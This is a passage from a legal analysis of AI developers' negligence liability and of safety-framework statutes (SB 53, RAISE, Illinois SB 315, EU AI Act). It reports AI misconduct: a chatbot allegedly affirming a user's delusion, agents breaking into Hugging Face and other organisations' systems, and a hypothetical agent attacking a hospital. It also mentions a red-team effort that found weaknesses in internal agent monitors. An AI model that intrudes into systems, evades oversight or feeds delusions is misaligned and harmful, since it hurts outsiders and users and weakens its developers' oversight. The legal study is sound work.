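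Negligent undertaking is more useful to people harmed by a developer's customer, because the developer less clearly owes them a duty. In February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege its investigators reviewed the shooter's ChatGPT conversations in June 2025, considered the threat credible and recommended telling the Canadian police. The plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, whose work includes public relations, overruled the investigators. OpenAI deactivated the shooter's account and says it learned of a second one only after the shooting.

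Because someone else carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it would matter a great deal if OpenAI's practice of screening conversations for threats amounted to an undertaking. But the victims would face the same difficulty over reliance, unless someone had relied on OpenAI to deal with the shooter's threats. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by September 18.

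### Lines v. OpenAI

One suit that expressly pleads negligent undertaking is Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT's GPT-4o model confirmed his delusion that he was Jesus for weeks before he attempted suicide in late March 2025. He survived and spent almost two weeks in the hospital. His complaint of July 1, 2026, makes seven claims, most of them about product safety. The last is negligent undertaking, which Lines brings only against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

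According to the complaint, OpenAI owed consumers a duty to make its products safe and had set up internal teams, with testing protocols and timelines, to meet it. Nobody expected Altman to do this work. But in spring 2024 he learned that Google would unveil a competing model on May 14, and he took charge so that GPT-4o could launch a day earlier. He allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time and cut safety testing to a week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4.

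Lines pleads that Altman's haste increased the risk to consumers, and that Altman had taken over a duty OpenAI owed them. The undertaking claim does not allege reliance or depend on a published safety framework. Suing Altman solves the problem of finding another party for whom the defendant acted, since that party is OpenAI. But it requires blaming an individual, which organizational fault is supposed to make unnecessary. If the theory succeeds, it will help people harmed because an executive interfered with a safety process more than people harmed because nobody carried the process out.

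Elsewhere in the complaint, Lines cites OpenAI's public promises: its founding pledge to benefit humanity, a 2023 statement that it was growing more cautious about releasing models, and an August 2025 description of how it monitors conversations and passes on worrying ones. He uses the company's safety marketing to support a separate claim that it misled consumers. OpenAI published the August description five months after his suicide attempt, so he cannot have relied on it, but it may help him show that such monitoring was feasible.

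The closest evidence of a broken internal rule is testimony from Helen Toner, a former board member, that Altman launched GPT-4 Turbo without a review by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board. But that testimony concerns a different model from GPT-4o. Altman's lawyers will presumably also point out that GPT-4o launched ten months and several updates before the suicide attempt, and question whether a longer test would have made a difference.

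One paragraph of the undertaking claim refers to "Sam's death", although Lines is alive. The passage probably comes from another complaint, in which case other plaintiffs are making the same argument.

These are still allegations. OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek real-world help, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness*. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that California's Judicial Council has brought GPT-4o suits from several counties together in San Francisco. As of December 1, 2026, families there did not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible, KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

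### Self-imposed rules in Germany

German law also treats a company's rules as evidence rather than as the standard. Section 276 of the Civil Code defines negligence as a failure to take the care that dealings with others require. This standard is objective, so a company cannot change it by writing its own rules. The hospital could not rely on § 823(2) either, because that provision imposes liability for violating a law meant to protect others, and a company's own policy is not a law.

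But the policy bears directly on Matusche-Beckmann's two conditions for organizational negligence, which are that the business could have foreseen the danger and that one could reasonably expect it to take the missing measure. D's promise to report agents' misbehavior is good evidence that it expected some. D would also struggle to argue that holding committee meetings was an unreasonable demand, since it chose to create the committee. German courts expect people with special knowledge to use it, so D could not excuse itself by arguing that an average developer would have known less.

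Written rules can also help a company's defense, as they did for the forwarding company whose container exploded. Whether the framework helps or hurts the developer, the parties would argue less in a German court than in an American one about whether the court should see it. American judges worry that jurors will mistake a company's promise for a legal requirement. German civil courts have no juries, so the judge can read the framework and decide how much of it goes beyond what reasonable care requires.

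### What a framework proves about foreseeability

A court that disregards D's rules might still consider its predictions. Suppose D promises in its framework to monitor agents and also explains that an agent might break into other people's computers. Courts exclude private rules because they may require more than the law does, but that reason does not apply to a description of a danger, which requires nothing. The hospital could therefore offer the description to show what D knew, even in a state that would not let it use the promise to show what D should have done.

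Och explains that courts often ask whether a reasonable company should have anticipated the general category of risk, not whether it could have predicted the particular outcome. Under that test, D did not have to foresee an attack on this particular hospital. If it had warned in writing that its agents might attack outsiders, it would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

This argument works only if the warning matches the harm. Safety frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, and a passage about biological weapons is poor evidence that a developer foresaw a chatbot feeding someone's delusions. Lines relies on other documents, and their dates matter. OpenAI published research linking emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness on March 21, 2025, about a week before his suicide attempt. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis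 or mania, but that figure does not prove what it knew in March. (The complaint converts it to about 800,000 people a week. With the 800 million users it assumes, the correct number is 560,000.)

A warning also does not establish how likely the danger was. US judges sometimes express reasonable care as a formula, proposed by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, that requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose five more analysts would have cost D $1.5 million a year, and the only possible loss was the hospital's $40 million. Hiring them would have been worthwhile if it cut the annual chance of that loss by more than 3.75 percentage points, since 0.0375 × $40 million is $1.5 million.

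The jury would not find that probability in D's framework. The framework might affect the jury's estimate of the loss, because a developer that warns of catastrophes concedes that the loss could be far greater than $40 million. But D would say that it listed remote dangers out of caution, and that it would be unfair to treat them as a forecast. This is the argument about ambition again, and it is fairly persuasive here.

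Internal records could show how likely the harm was. If D's tests had shown agents leaving their permitted bounds once in 200 runs, the jury would have something much closer to a probability. If OpenAI's investigators did identify a credible threat from the Tumbler Ridge shooter, that finding is far better evidence of foreseeability than anything in the company's published policies.

For some accidents, the framework may not be needed to show that the developer should have foreseen the danger. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no developer can plausibly say that it never imagined such an accident. In 2025, Kierans and colleagues had already cited warnings that AI systems used inside a company could operate with expanded permissions and establish themselves beyond the company's own computers. A framework adds most when the accident is the first of its kind. Other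 people's warnings also limit what a developer could gain by leaving a danger out of its framework, because the legal test is what the developer should have known.

Foreseeability is probably the easiest part of the hospital's case. D knew that its agents might misbehave, which is why it promised to watch them. The hospital still needs a way to show how many analysts a reasonable developer would have hired.

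## Industry practice as the measure of fault

The hospital can show that Developer D foresaw the danger and promised to watch for it, but it cannot tell a jury how many analysts D should have had. Lawyers usually answer this sort of question by looking at the company's competitors. If D's competitors employ one analyst for every 200 alerts a day and D employs one for every 1,000, the hospital has a useful comparison. If no competitor monitors its agents, D will argue that it was the most careful developer in the industry.

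### What a custom proves

US courts accept customary practice in a business as evidence of what reasonable care requires. New York's highest court explained why in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), which appears in OpenCasebook's *Supplemental Chapters*. In July 1976, Vincent Trimarco was getting out of the bath in his rented apartment when the sliding door, made of ordinary glass, shattered and cut him badly. An expert testified that shatterproof material had been commonly used for bathroom enclosures since the early 1950s. The landlord's own managing agent agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords who needed new shower glass had customarily chosen plastic or safety glass.

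The court reasoned that a custom reflects the experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others in the business a chance to learn the safer way. A custom need not be universal, but it must be "fairly well defined", so that the defendant either knew of it or was careless in not knowing of it. The jury must still decide whether the custom is reasonable. The court thought Trimarco's evidence could support a verdict for him, but it ordered a new trial because the jury had also heard about a statute that did not cover his door.

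Following a custom is likewise only evidence of care. In the classic case, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York in March 1928. A gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow. A station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and the evening forecast would have warned the tugs' masters. They missed it because the only radios on board were their private sets, which were not working. Four other tows had already taken shelter after hearing the morning forecast or something like it.

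The tugs' owner argued that it had no duty to provide radios, but Hand (1932) disagreed in *The T.J. Hooper*. A suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and a great protection to the barges. Hand accepted that prudent practice is usually common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

Hand wrote that line in a case where he found "no custom at all", because some tugs had radios and others did not. Lawyers often quote the line as though he had condemned a whole industry. If some owners thought a radio necessary, he wrote, the court could at least say that "they were right, and the others too slack". According to Quimbee's *The T.J. Hooper*, a witness for the tugs' owner testified that 90% of coastal tugs carried radios. Hand counted only one company that supplied them, so perhaps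 most of the other radios belonged to the crews. Either way, the case is a better precedent against a developer that falls behind some of its competitors than against one that does what all of them do.

### Judging doctors by what doctors do

Medicine is the main exception. A doctor who treats a patient as other doctors would is usually not negligent, even if a jury thinks the whole profession should do better. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) explains that courts apply this customary standard to doctors and lawyers because experts in both fields often disagree about best practice. A doctor may even follow a school of thought that most colleagues reject.

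Courts occasionally override the profession's standard. When a Washington State court decided *Helling v. Carey* in 1974, eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. The court held that it could set the standard itself and find them negligent for omitting the test. A Vermont court cited the case alongside Hand's opinion in a 1998 decision that Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* quotes.

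Choi, a law professor, thinks customary care may suit the people who build AI better than reasonable care does, because their methods are changing quickly and vary from one use to another. A customary care standard would require experts to describe the industry's actual practices in court, which would make those practices more public. Courts could still condemn practices that are obviously bad even to non-experts.

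Choi's proposal fits D's case badly. Choi wants the law to examine the conduct of the people who design, test and maintain AI systems, but D's analyst and engineer would pass that examination. The hospital would have to apply the customary standard to D as a company, which is doubtful even in medicine, since the defendant hospital in *Darling* argued that it owed only the care customary in its community and lost.

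It is also hard to say which profession's customs would apply, because AI engineers need no license and have no common training. Choi does not think licensing is essential, but acknowledges that long efforts to define reasonable software development have failed. Choi is still somewhat optimistic, because only a small number of people build advanced AI and their techniques are fairly similar.

With only five or six AI developers, a custom would also shift whenever one or two of them changed their minds, whereas no single medical practice can change what thousands of eye doctors do. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, worry that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions for its safeguards, the others will come under pressure to match it. Under a customary standard, each such change would lower the legal requirement too. Hand's rule avoids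 this because it allows a court to find the entire industry careless.

### Technical norms in Germany

German courts take much the same view of industry practice as Hand did. They often refer to technical norms, such as the specifications of DIN, the German standards institute. Its committees include manufacturers, users and researchers, and anyone can comment on a draft. In a 1998 dispute over soundproofing, the *Bundesgerichtshof* described these norms as private recommendations that may match accepted engineering practice or lag behind it.

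A business that ignores a relevant norm will have trouble showing that it took care. Following the norm helps, but the norm is usually a minimum, and the business must do more if it can see a danger that the norm does not address. The *Bundesgerichtshof* treated industry custom similarly in 2009, in a case where a car's side airbags went off on a rough roadside verge. It held that a manufacturer must meet the current state of science and technology, and that the industry's usual precautions may fall short of it.

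A safety framework is a weaker reference point than a DIN norm because a single company writes it about itself and can change it without anyone else's approval. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a DIN norm. A proper norm on monitoring AI agents would help the hospital more than D's framework does, because D could not dismiss it as its own ambition.

### Do AI developers have a custom?

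METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, found that all twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine have conditions for stopping a release, and eight have conditions for halting development. These overlaps look like the beginnings of an industry custom, but METR cautions that each policy is unique, and developers whose frameworks share a heading may do quite different things under it.

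*Thresholds.* Several developers have revised their frameworks since METR's comparison. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) collects every public version up to September 2026. The table gives Zhu's dates and what METR, Zhu, and Anterola and colleagues found about seven developers' thresholds.

| Developer | Latest version | How the developer sets its thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Describes what AI systems could do; no threshold for cyberattacks |
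| OpenAI | April 2025 | Describes capabilities at two levels, High and Critical; covers cyberattacks |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Judged cyberattacks, in its 2025 version, by the expected harm a model would add |
| Meta | April 2026 | Judged models, in its 2025 version, by whether they would uniquely enable specified threats |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Graded capabilities in words from low to critical in its 2025 version |
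| xAI | June 2026 | Judges whether each risk is acceptable; dropped a numerical test of honesty |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Names critical capabilities in weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research |

The differences matter in a case like D's. Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's cyber threshold describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on the harm it would add, so the same model could cross one threshold and not the other. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at its two closest competitors. So when OpenAI placed a model at that level in September 2026, a court could not have used a matching rule at either company to judge whether OpenAI's response was normal. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes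 that five developers share the principle of thresholds but differ substantially in how they apply and test them.

*Testing before internal use.* Nine of METR's twelve developers specify when or how often they will evaluate models. D never released its agent, so the relevant practice is evaluating a model before the developer's own staff start using it. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers significant agents that the company uses only internally. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it would review large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Meta's risk assessment considered internal use as one kind of release. Anthropic's Risk Reports follow a regular schedule and are not a test that each model must pass before anyone at the company can use it.

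Even a developer that tests first can miss a great deal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff access to a model built for long tasks, which failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, and began monitoring the model's work from start to finish before letting some staff use it again.

*Monitoring of internal agents.* D promised this precaution, which is not among METR's nine common elements. Some developers have such monitoring. In March 2026, a METR staff member published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, but the exercise at least confirms that the systems exist. OpenAI now monitors whole sessions, which Constantin reported takes considerable computing power. Google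 DeepMind's 2025 framework treats automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a possible safeguard against deception, which is narrower than monitoring everything an agent does.

Several developers face the same danger. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models got into real organizations' systems during evaluations. But these incidents do not prove that developers take the same precautions, which is what an industry custom requires.

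*Independent review.* METR found commitments to accountability in all twelve frameworks, but it counted internal as well as external oversight. Anthropic's policy has a detailed section on choosing outside reviewers and giving them access, and METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Microsoft's 2025 framework relied on internal auditors and the board. OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep enabling outside research and government access. Zhu found that the 2025 version reduced this promise to a clause leaving outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and that OpenAI's list of twelve changes did not mention it.

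METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. But assessing what a model might do is different from checking whether a company keeps its promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside checks on compliance are limited so far and that no standardized audits exist.

The frameworks are also changing quickly. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions and identified 306 significant changes to existing ones, 75% of which weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework. That percentage excludes the 173 commitments developers added, and language models did most of the coding, with Zhu as the only human coder. Still, the wording of these commitments is not stable. In March 2025, for example, Meta replaced its framework with a file that had the same version number but no longer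 covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

All of this evidence is about documents. The custom in *Trimarco* was what landlords actually installed, which an experienced manager could describe from memory. A framework shows what a developer plans or promises to do, and D's own framework illustrates how much that may differ from what the developer does.

### Have voluntary commitments already set the standard?

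Kierans and colleagues believe an accepted standard of practice already exists. They argue that a developer of the most capable models must keep thorough records of its testing and safeguards and have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. On this view, a developer without such a plan is liable for the resulting damage.

Kierans and colleagues start from NIST's voluntary guidance on AI risk, whose suggested actions include making a plan of this kind. NIST lets companies apply the guidance as their needs and resources allow, but Kierans and colleagues reply that these developers talk openly about grave risks and can afford to train enormously expensive models. In 2023, companies also promised the White House that they would work toward shared standards, citing NIST's guidance as an example.

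But they concede that many developers did not appear to have such a plan. If so, having one was not the accepted practice, and they have to argue that it was the reasonable practice. That argument is sound under *The T.J. Hooper*, but a jury would still have to accept it. Industry practice has also since moved in both directions. By December 2025, METR had found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks. Two months later, in a revision that Zhu examined, Anthropic loosened its commitments to act alone.

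A court can compare D with five competitors if they do the same work, so the small number of developers is not a decisive objection. Differences between their frameworks are a bigger problem, because "monitoring" might mean reading every alert at one company and sampling a few sessions at another. Secrecy is also a problem. A custom counts against D partly because D could have learned from it, and D cannot learn from practices that its competitors keep secret. Publications by OpenAI and METR have made D's ignorance somewhat harder to excuse.

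Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a more gradual process, in which standards and tort law strengthen each other. Standards give courts a baseline for reasonable care, and courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. The threat of liability in turn gives companies a reason to meet or exceed the standards. Regulators can help by encouraging industry to write them. The process could take a long time, however, because most claims settle before a judge rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that many leading AI researchers have close professional and social ties to the developers, which may make it difficult to find a reliable expert on what developers ought to do.

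Anterola and colleagues have tried to design the baseline this process needs, a common minimum for cyber and biological risks based on the harm a model adds. For each type of attack, they multiply the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product calculated without AI. Suppose that without AI, hackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for an expected harm of $20 million. If a model lets them make 2,000 attempts and succeed 3% of the time, the expected harm rises to $60 million, so the model has added $40 million.

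The method would make different companies' thresholds comparable, but Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber figures as illustrative and found too little evidence to set any figure for biological weapons. They had more success with automated AI research, where one measure of the pace of progress could cover the wording used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Agreement on that threshold may therefore come sooner, but it would not help the hospital, which needs a standard for monitoring agents.

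### If three of five competitors monitor their agents

Suppose that D has five close competitors and that three of them monitor all their internal agents, with one analyst for every 200 alerts a day, while D has one for every 1,000. Under *Trimarco*, a practice need not be universal, and the three competitors' practice is specific enough for a jury to compare with D's. Even if three out of five is too few to make a custom, *The T.J. Hooper* helps the hospital, because Hand sided with the tug owners who had thought radios necessary.

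D would probably look for differences between its competitors and itself. Their agents might have more freedom than D's, or produce more serious alerts. If the competitors had hired their analysts only a month before the attack, D could say it had no time to learn from them. The *Trimarco* court left a similar question to the jury, which had to decide whether a growing custom had made an older type of door unreasonable by the date of the accident. The hospital would also need proof of what the three companies do, as opposed to what they publish.

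If the court adopted customary care instead, D could argue that it belonged to a respectable minority with the other two companies. This would be a weak defense for D in particular. A doctor who follows a minority school has chosen a different treatment, whereas D chose monitoring, as the majority did, but did not pay for enough of it. D had committed in its framework to monitoring all its agents.

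### If none of them does

If none of the five monitors its internal agents, D can truthfully say that even its small team was more than anyone else had, and its argument about ambition is at its strongest. The hospital then has to convince the jury that the whole industry is careless. It cannot rely on Hand's remark about slack owners, because no competitor has thought the precaution necessary.

The hospital could still use Hand's reasons for wanting radios on tugs. Radios were cheap, and five more analysts at $1.5 million a year would cost little next to D's other spending. Radios were also reliable if the crew maintained them. The reliability of monitoring is harder to defend, since METR's tester found ways around Anthropic's systems, though an imperfect monitor may still catch a clumsy agent. Hand also stressed that the tugs had no other way to learn of the coming storm. A developer without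 monitoring may likewise hear of a break-in only from the victim, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. D's framework would then be the hospital's best evidence that at least one developer considered monitoring practical.

A jury could find for the hospital on this evidence, but the outcome is much less certain than when three competitors monitor. Under customary care, D would very likely win unless the court considered running unwatched agents obviously unacceptable or was as willing as the *Helling* court to overrule the experts. In Germany, the competitors' inaction would not excuse D. The hospital would need a technical expert to testify that adequate monitoring was possible at the time and that a careful developer could reasonably have been expected to pay for it.

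## Statutes that bind developers to their published frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, whatever level of safety the frameworks promise. Under such a law, Developer D commits a violation if it never convenes the committee it promised, even if its agents never harm anyone. A legislature could also decide how many analysts D should have had, which would remove the need to study D's competitors, but none has done so.

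### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The duties most relevant here apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. We assume D is a large developer.

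A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the response to incidents. Two of the topics closely match D's promises: internal governance to ensure that the company carries out its framework, and the risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

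If D ignores its framework, California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. He does not have to show that anyone was hurt or that a reasonable developer would have made the same promise. D therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that its framework was ambitious, though that argument has some force in a negligence case.

A developer bound to its published framework can make compliance easier by promising less. SB 53 lists what a framework must discuss but mostly leaves the level of safety to the developer. A developer that describes weak monitoring and then does only that much appears to comply. SB 53 has no equivalent of the Italian test, which requires judges to decide whether a company's organizational model was suitable. It does define a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so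 an empty document might not qualify.

D can also change its promises. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. It needs nobody's approval, even to weaken the framework. D could abolish its safety committee on June 1 and tell the public on July 1. Anthropic's own policy sets an earlier deadline for publication, the day the change takes effect. Still, a later amendment would not excuse the meetings that D had already missed.

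California chose this approach deliberately. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as letting developers, who have much of the technical expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

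This approach depends on the state's ability to check whether developers comply. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But lawmakers removed independent audits from the bill, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". He will need them because only he can sue for the penalties.

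Employees may be the Attorney General's best source. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to him, and it lets them sue over retaliation. This would probably protect D's overworked analyst in reporting that the committee never meets. A large developer must also give such employees an anonymous internal channel and share their reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. If the analyst used that channel, D's directors would struggle to claim to shareholders later that they had assumed the committee was meeting.

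Enforcement depends largely on which document contains a promise, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate documents for their statutory duties. If D promised to monitor all its agents only in a voluntary policy, it could argue that SB 53 does not bind it to that promise. The attorney general could then rely on another provision, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But that provision does not cover statements that D made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

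The penalties are low for companies of this size. In the earlier example, five more analysts would have cost D $1.5 million a year, while the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. The statute does not specify how to count violations. If D had promised monthly meetings and held none for a year, the attorney general might count twelve violations and ask for $12 million. D would reply that it had committed only one. SB 53 also does not expressly authorize an injunction to enforce a framework, so an order to convene the committee would probably have to rest on another law.

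### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court could have applied that rule regardless of what a company had written in its own framework. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that version with a text that copies most of SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

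New York's law still differs from California's. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten topics, whereas a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office might therefore require D to publish the size of its monitoring team, but it has no express power to set that size.

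Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a yearly independent audit to the duty to publish and follow a framework. Large developers must register from January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit requirements both begin on January 1, 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result.

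The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority to carry out the framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An auditor who asked for D's committee minutes would quickly learn that there were none.

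However, the auditor checks whether D complies with the framework and the rest of the statutory requirements, not whether the framework is adequate. If D had promised one meeting a year and held it, the auditor would have nothing to report on that point. Suitable auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence from developers.

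Other states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It adds that the federal government has opposed state regulation of the most advanced AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could remove the duties it imposes.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

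The EU AI Act imposes some duties regardless of what a developer has promised. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, are presumed to fall into this category.

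These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, although developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall a model.

Article 55 is very general. The safety and security chapter of a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills in the details for models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show it in another adequate way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

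Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework, gives it to the Commission's AI Office and carries it out. It sets its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable, so the EU also leaves the level of safety partly to the company. But the developer has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. It should go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must usually bring in independent evaluators.

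The chapter also requires developers to assign responsibility for systemic risks throughout the company and to give the people responsible appropriate resources, including enough staff. The AI Office could find D's team too small even if D had never promised a bigger one, although the chapter doesn't set a specific ratio, such as one analyst for every 200 alerts. The American statutes do not allow that finding without such a promise.

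But the Act might not cover D's agent. One of its recitals excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. D could rely on this if it had built the agent on a model it never released outside the company, but its argument would be much weaker if it also sold that model in Europe.

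| Law | Duty to have and follow a framework | Who sets the level of safety | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Developer | Developer describes its own approach | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Developer | Developer describes its own approach | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
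| Illinois SB 315 | From January 1, 2028 | Developer | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act, with the code | Since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 | Developer, but the Commission can demand more | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in early February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging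 safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". On OpenAI's reading, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI's tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model.

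The Midas Project responded that an older, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

SB 53 does not specify how courts should interpret an ambiguous framework. In contract cases, judges often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it, which would hurt a developer such as OpenAI. In cases about penalties, they tend to resolve doubts in the defendant's favor. If courts took the second approach to frameworks, vague wording would protect the developer that wrote it.

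The second complaint seems stronger because it depends less on interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it keeps for statutory purposes. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four risks and assigning a tier from one to three for each risk. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year.

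OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, one of the four risks in the newer document.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. But SB 53 also requires a large developer releasing a new model to publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework and their results. So if OpenAI assigned no tiers, it apparently did not follow its framework, and if it did assign them, it apparently left out results it had to publish. Its best answer is probably that the Preparedness assessments were the ones its framework required, but that is hard to maintain for a risk those assessments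 do not include.

OpenAI's document covers the same four risks as the EU code. OpenAI may have included loss of control mainly to satisfy European rules, but once that promise is in its California framework, Bonta can enforce it too. A developer that uses one document for several governments can therefore take on duties that no single government would have imposed.

Neither complaint appears to have produced a public finding. After the first, Bonta's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project cannot itself sue OpenAI for the penalties. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

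### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 had been in force for more than six months. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to meet the statute's reporting threshold. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and the statute recognizes only four kinds:

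- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

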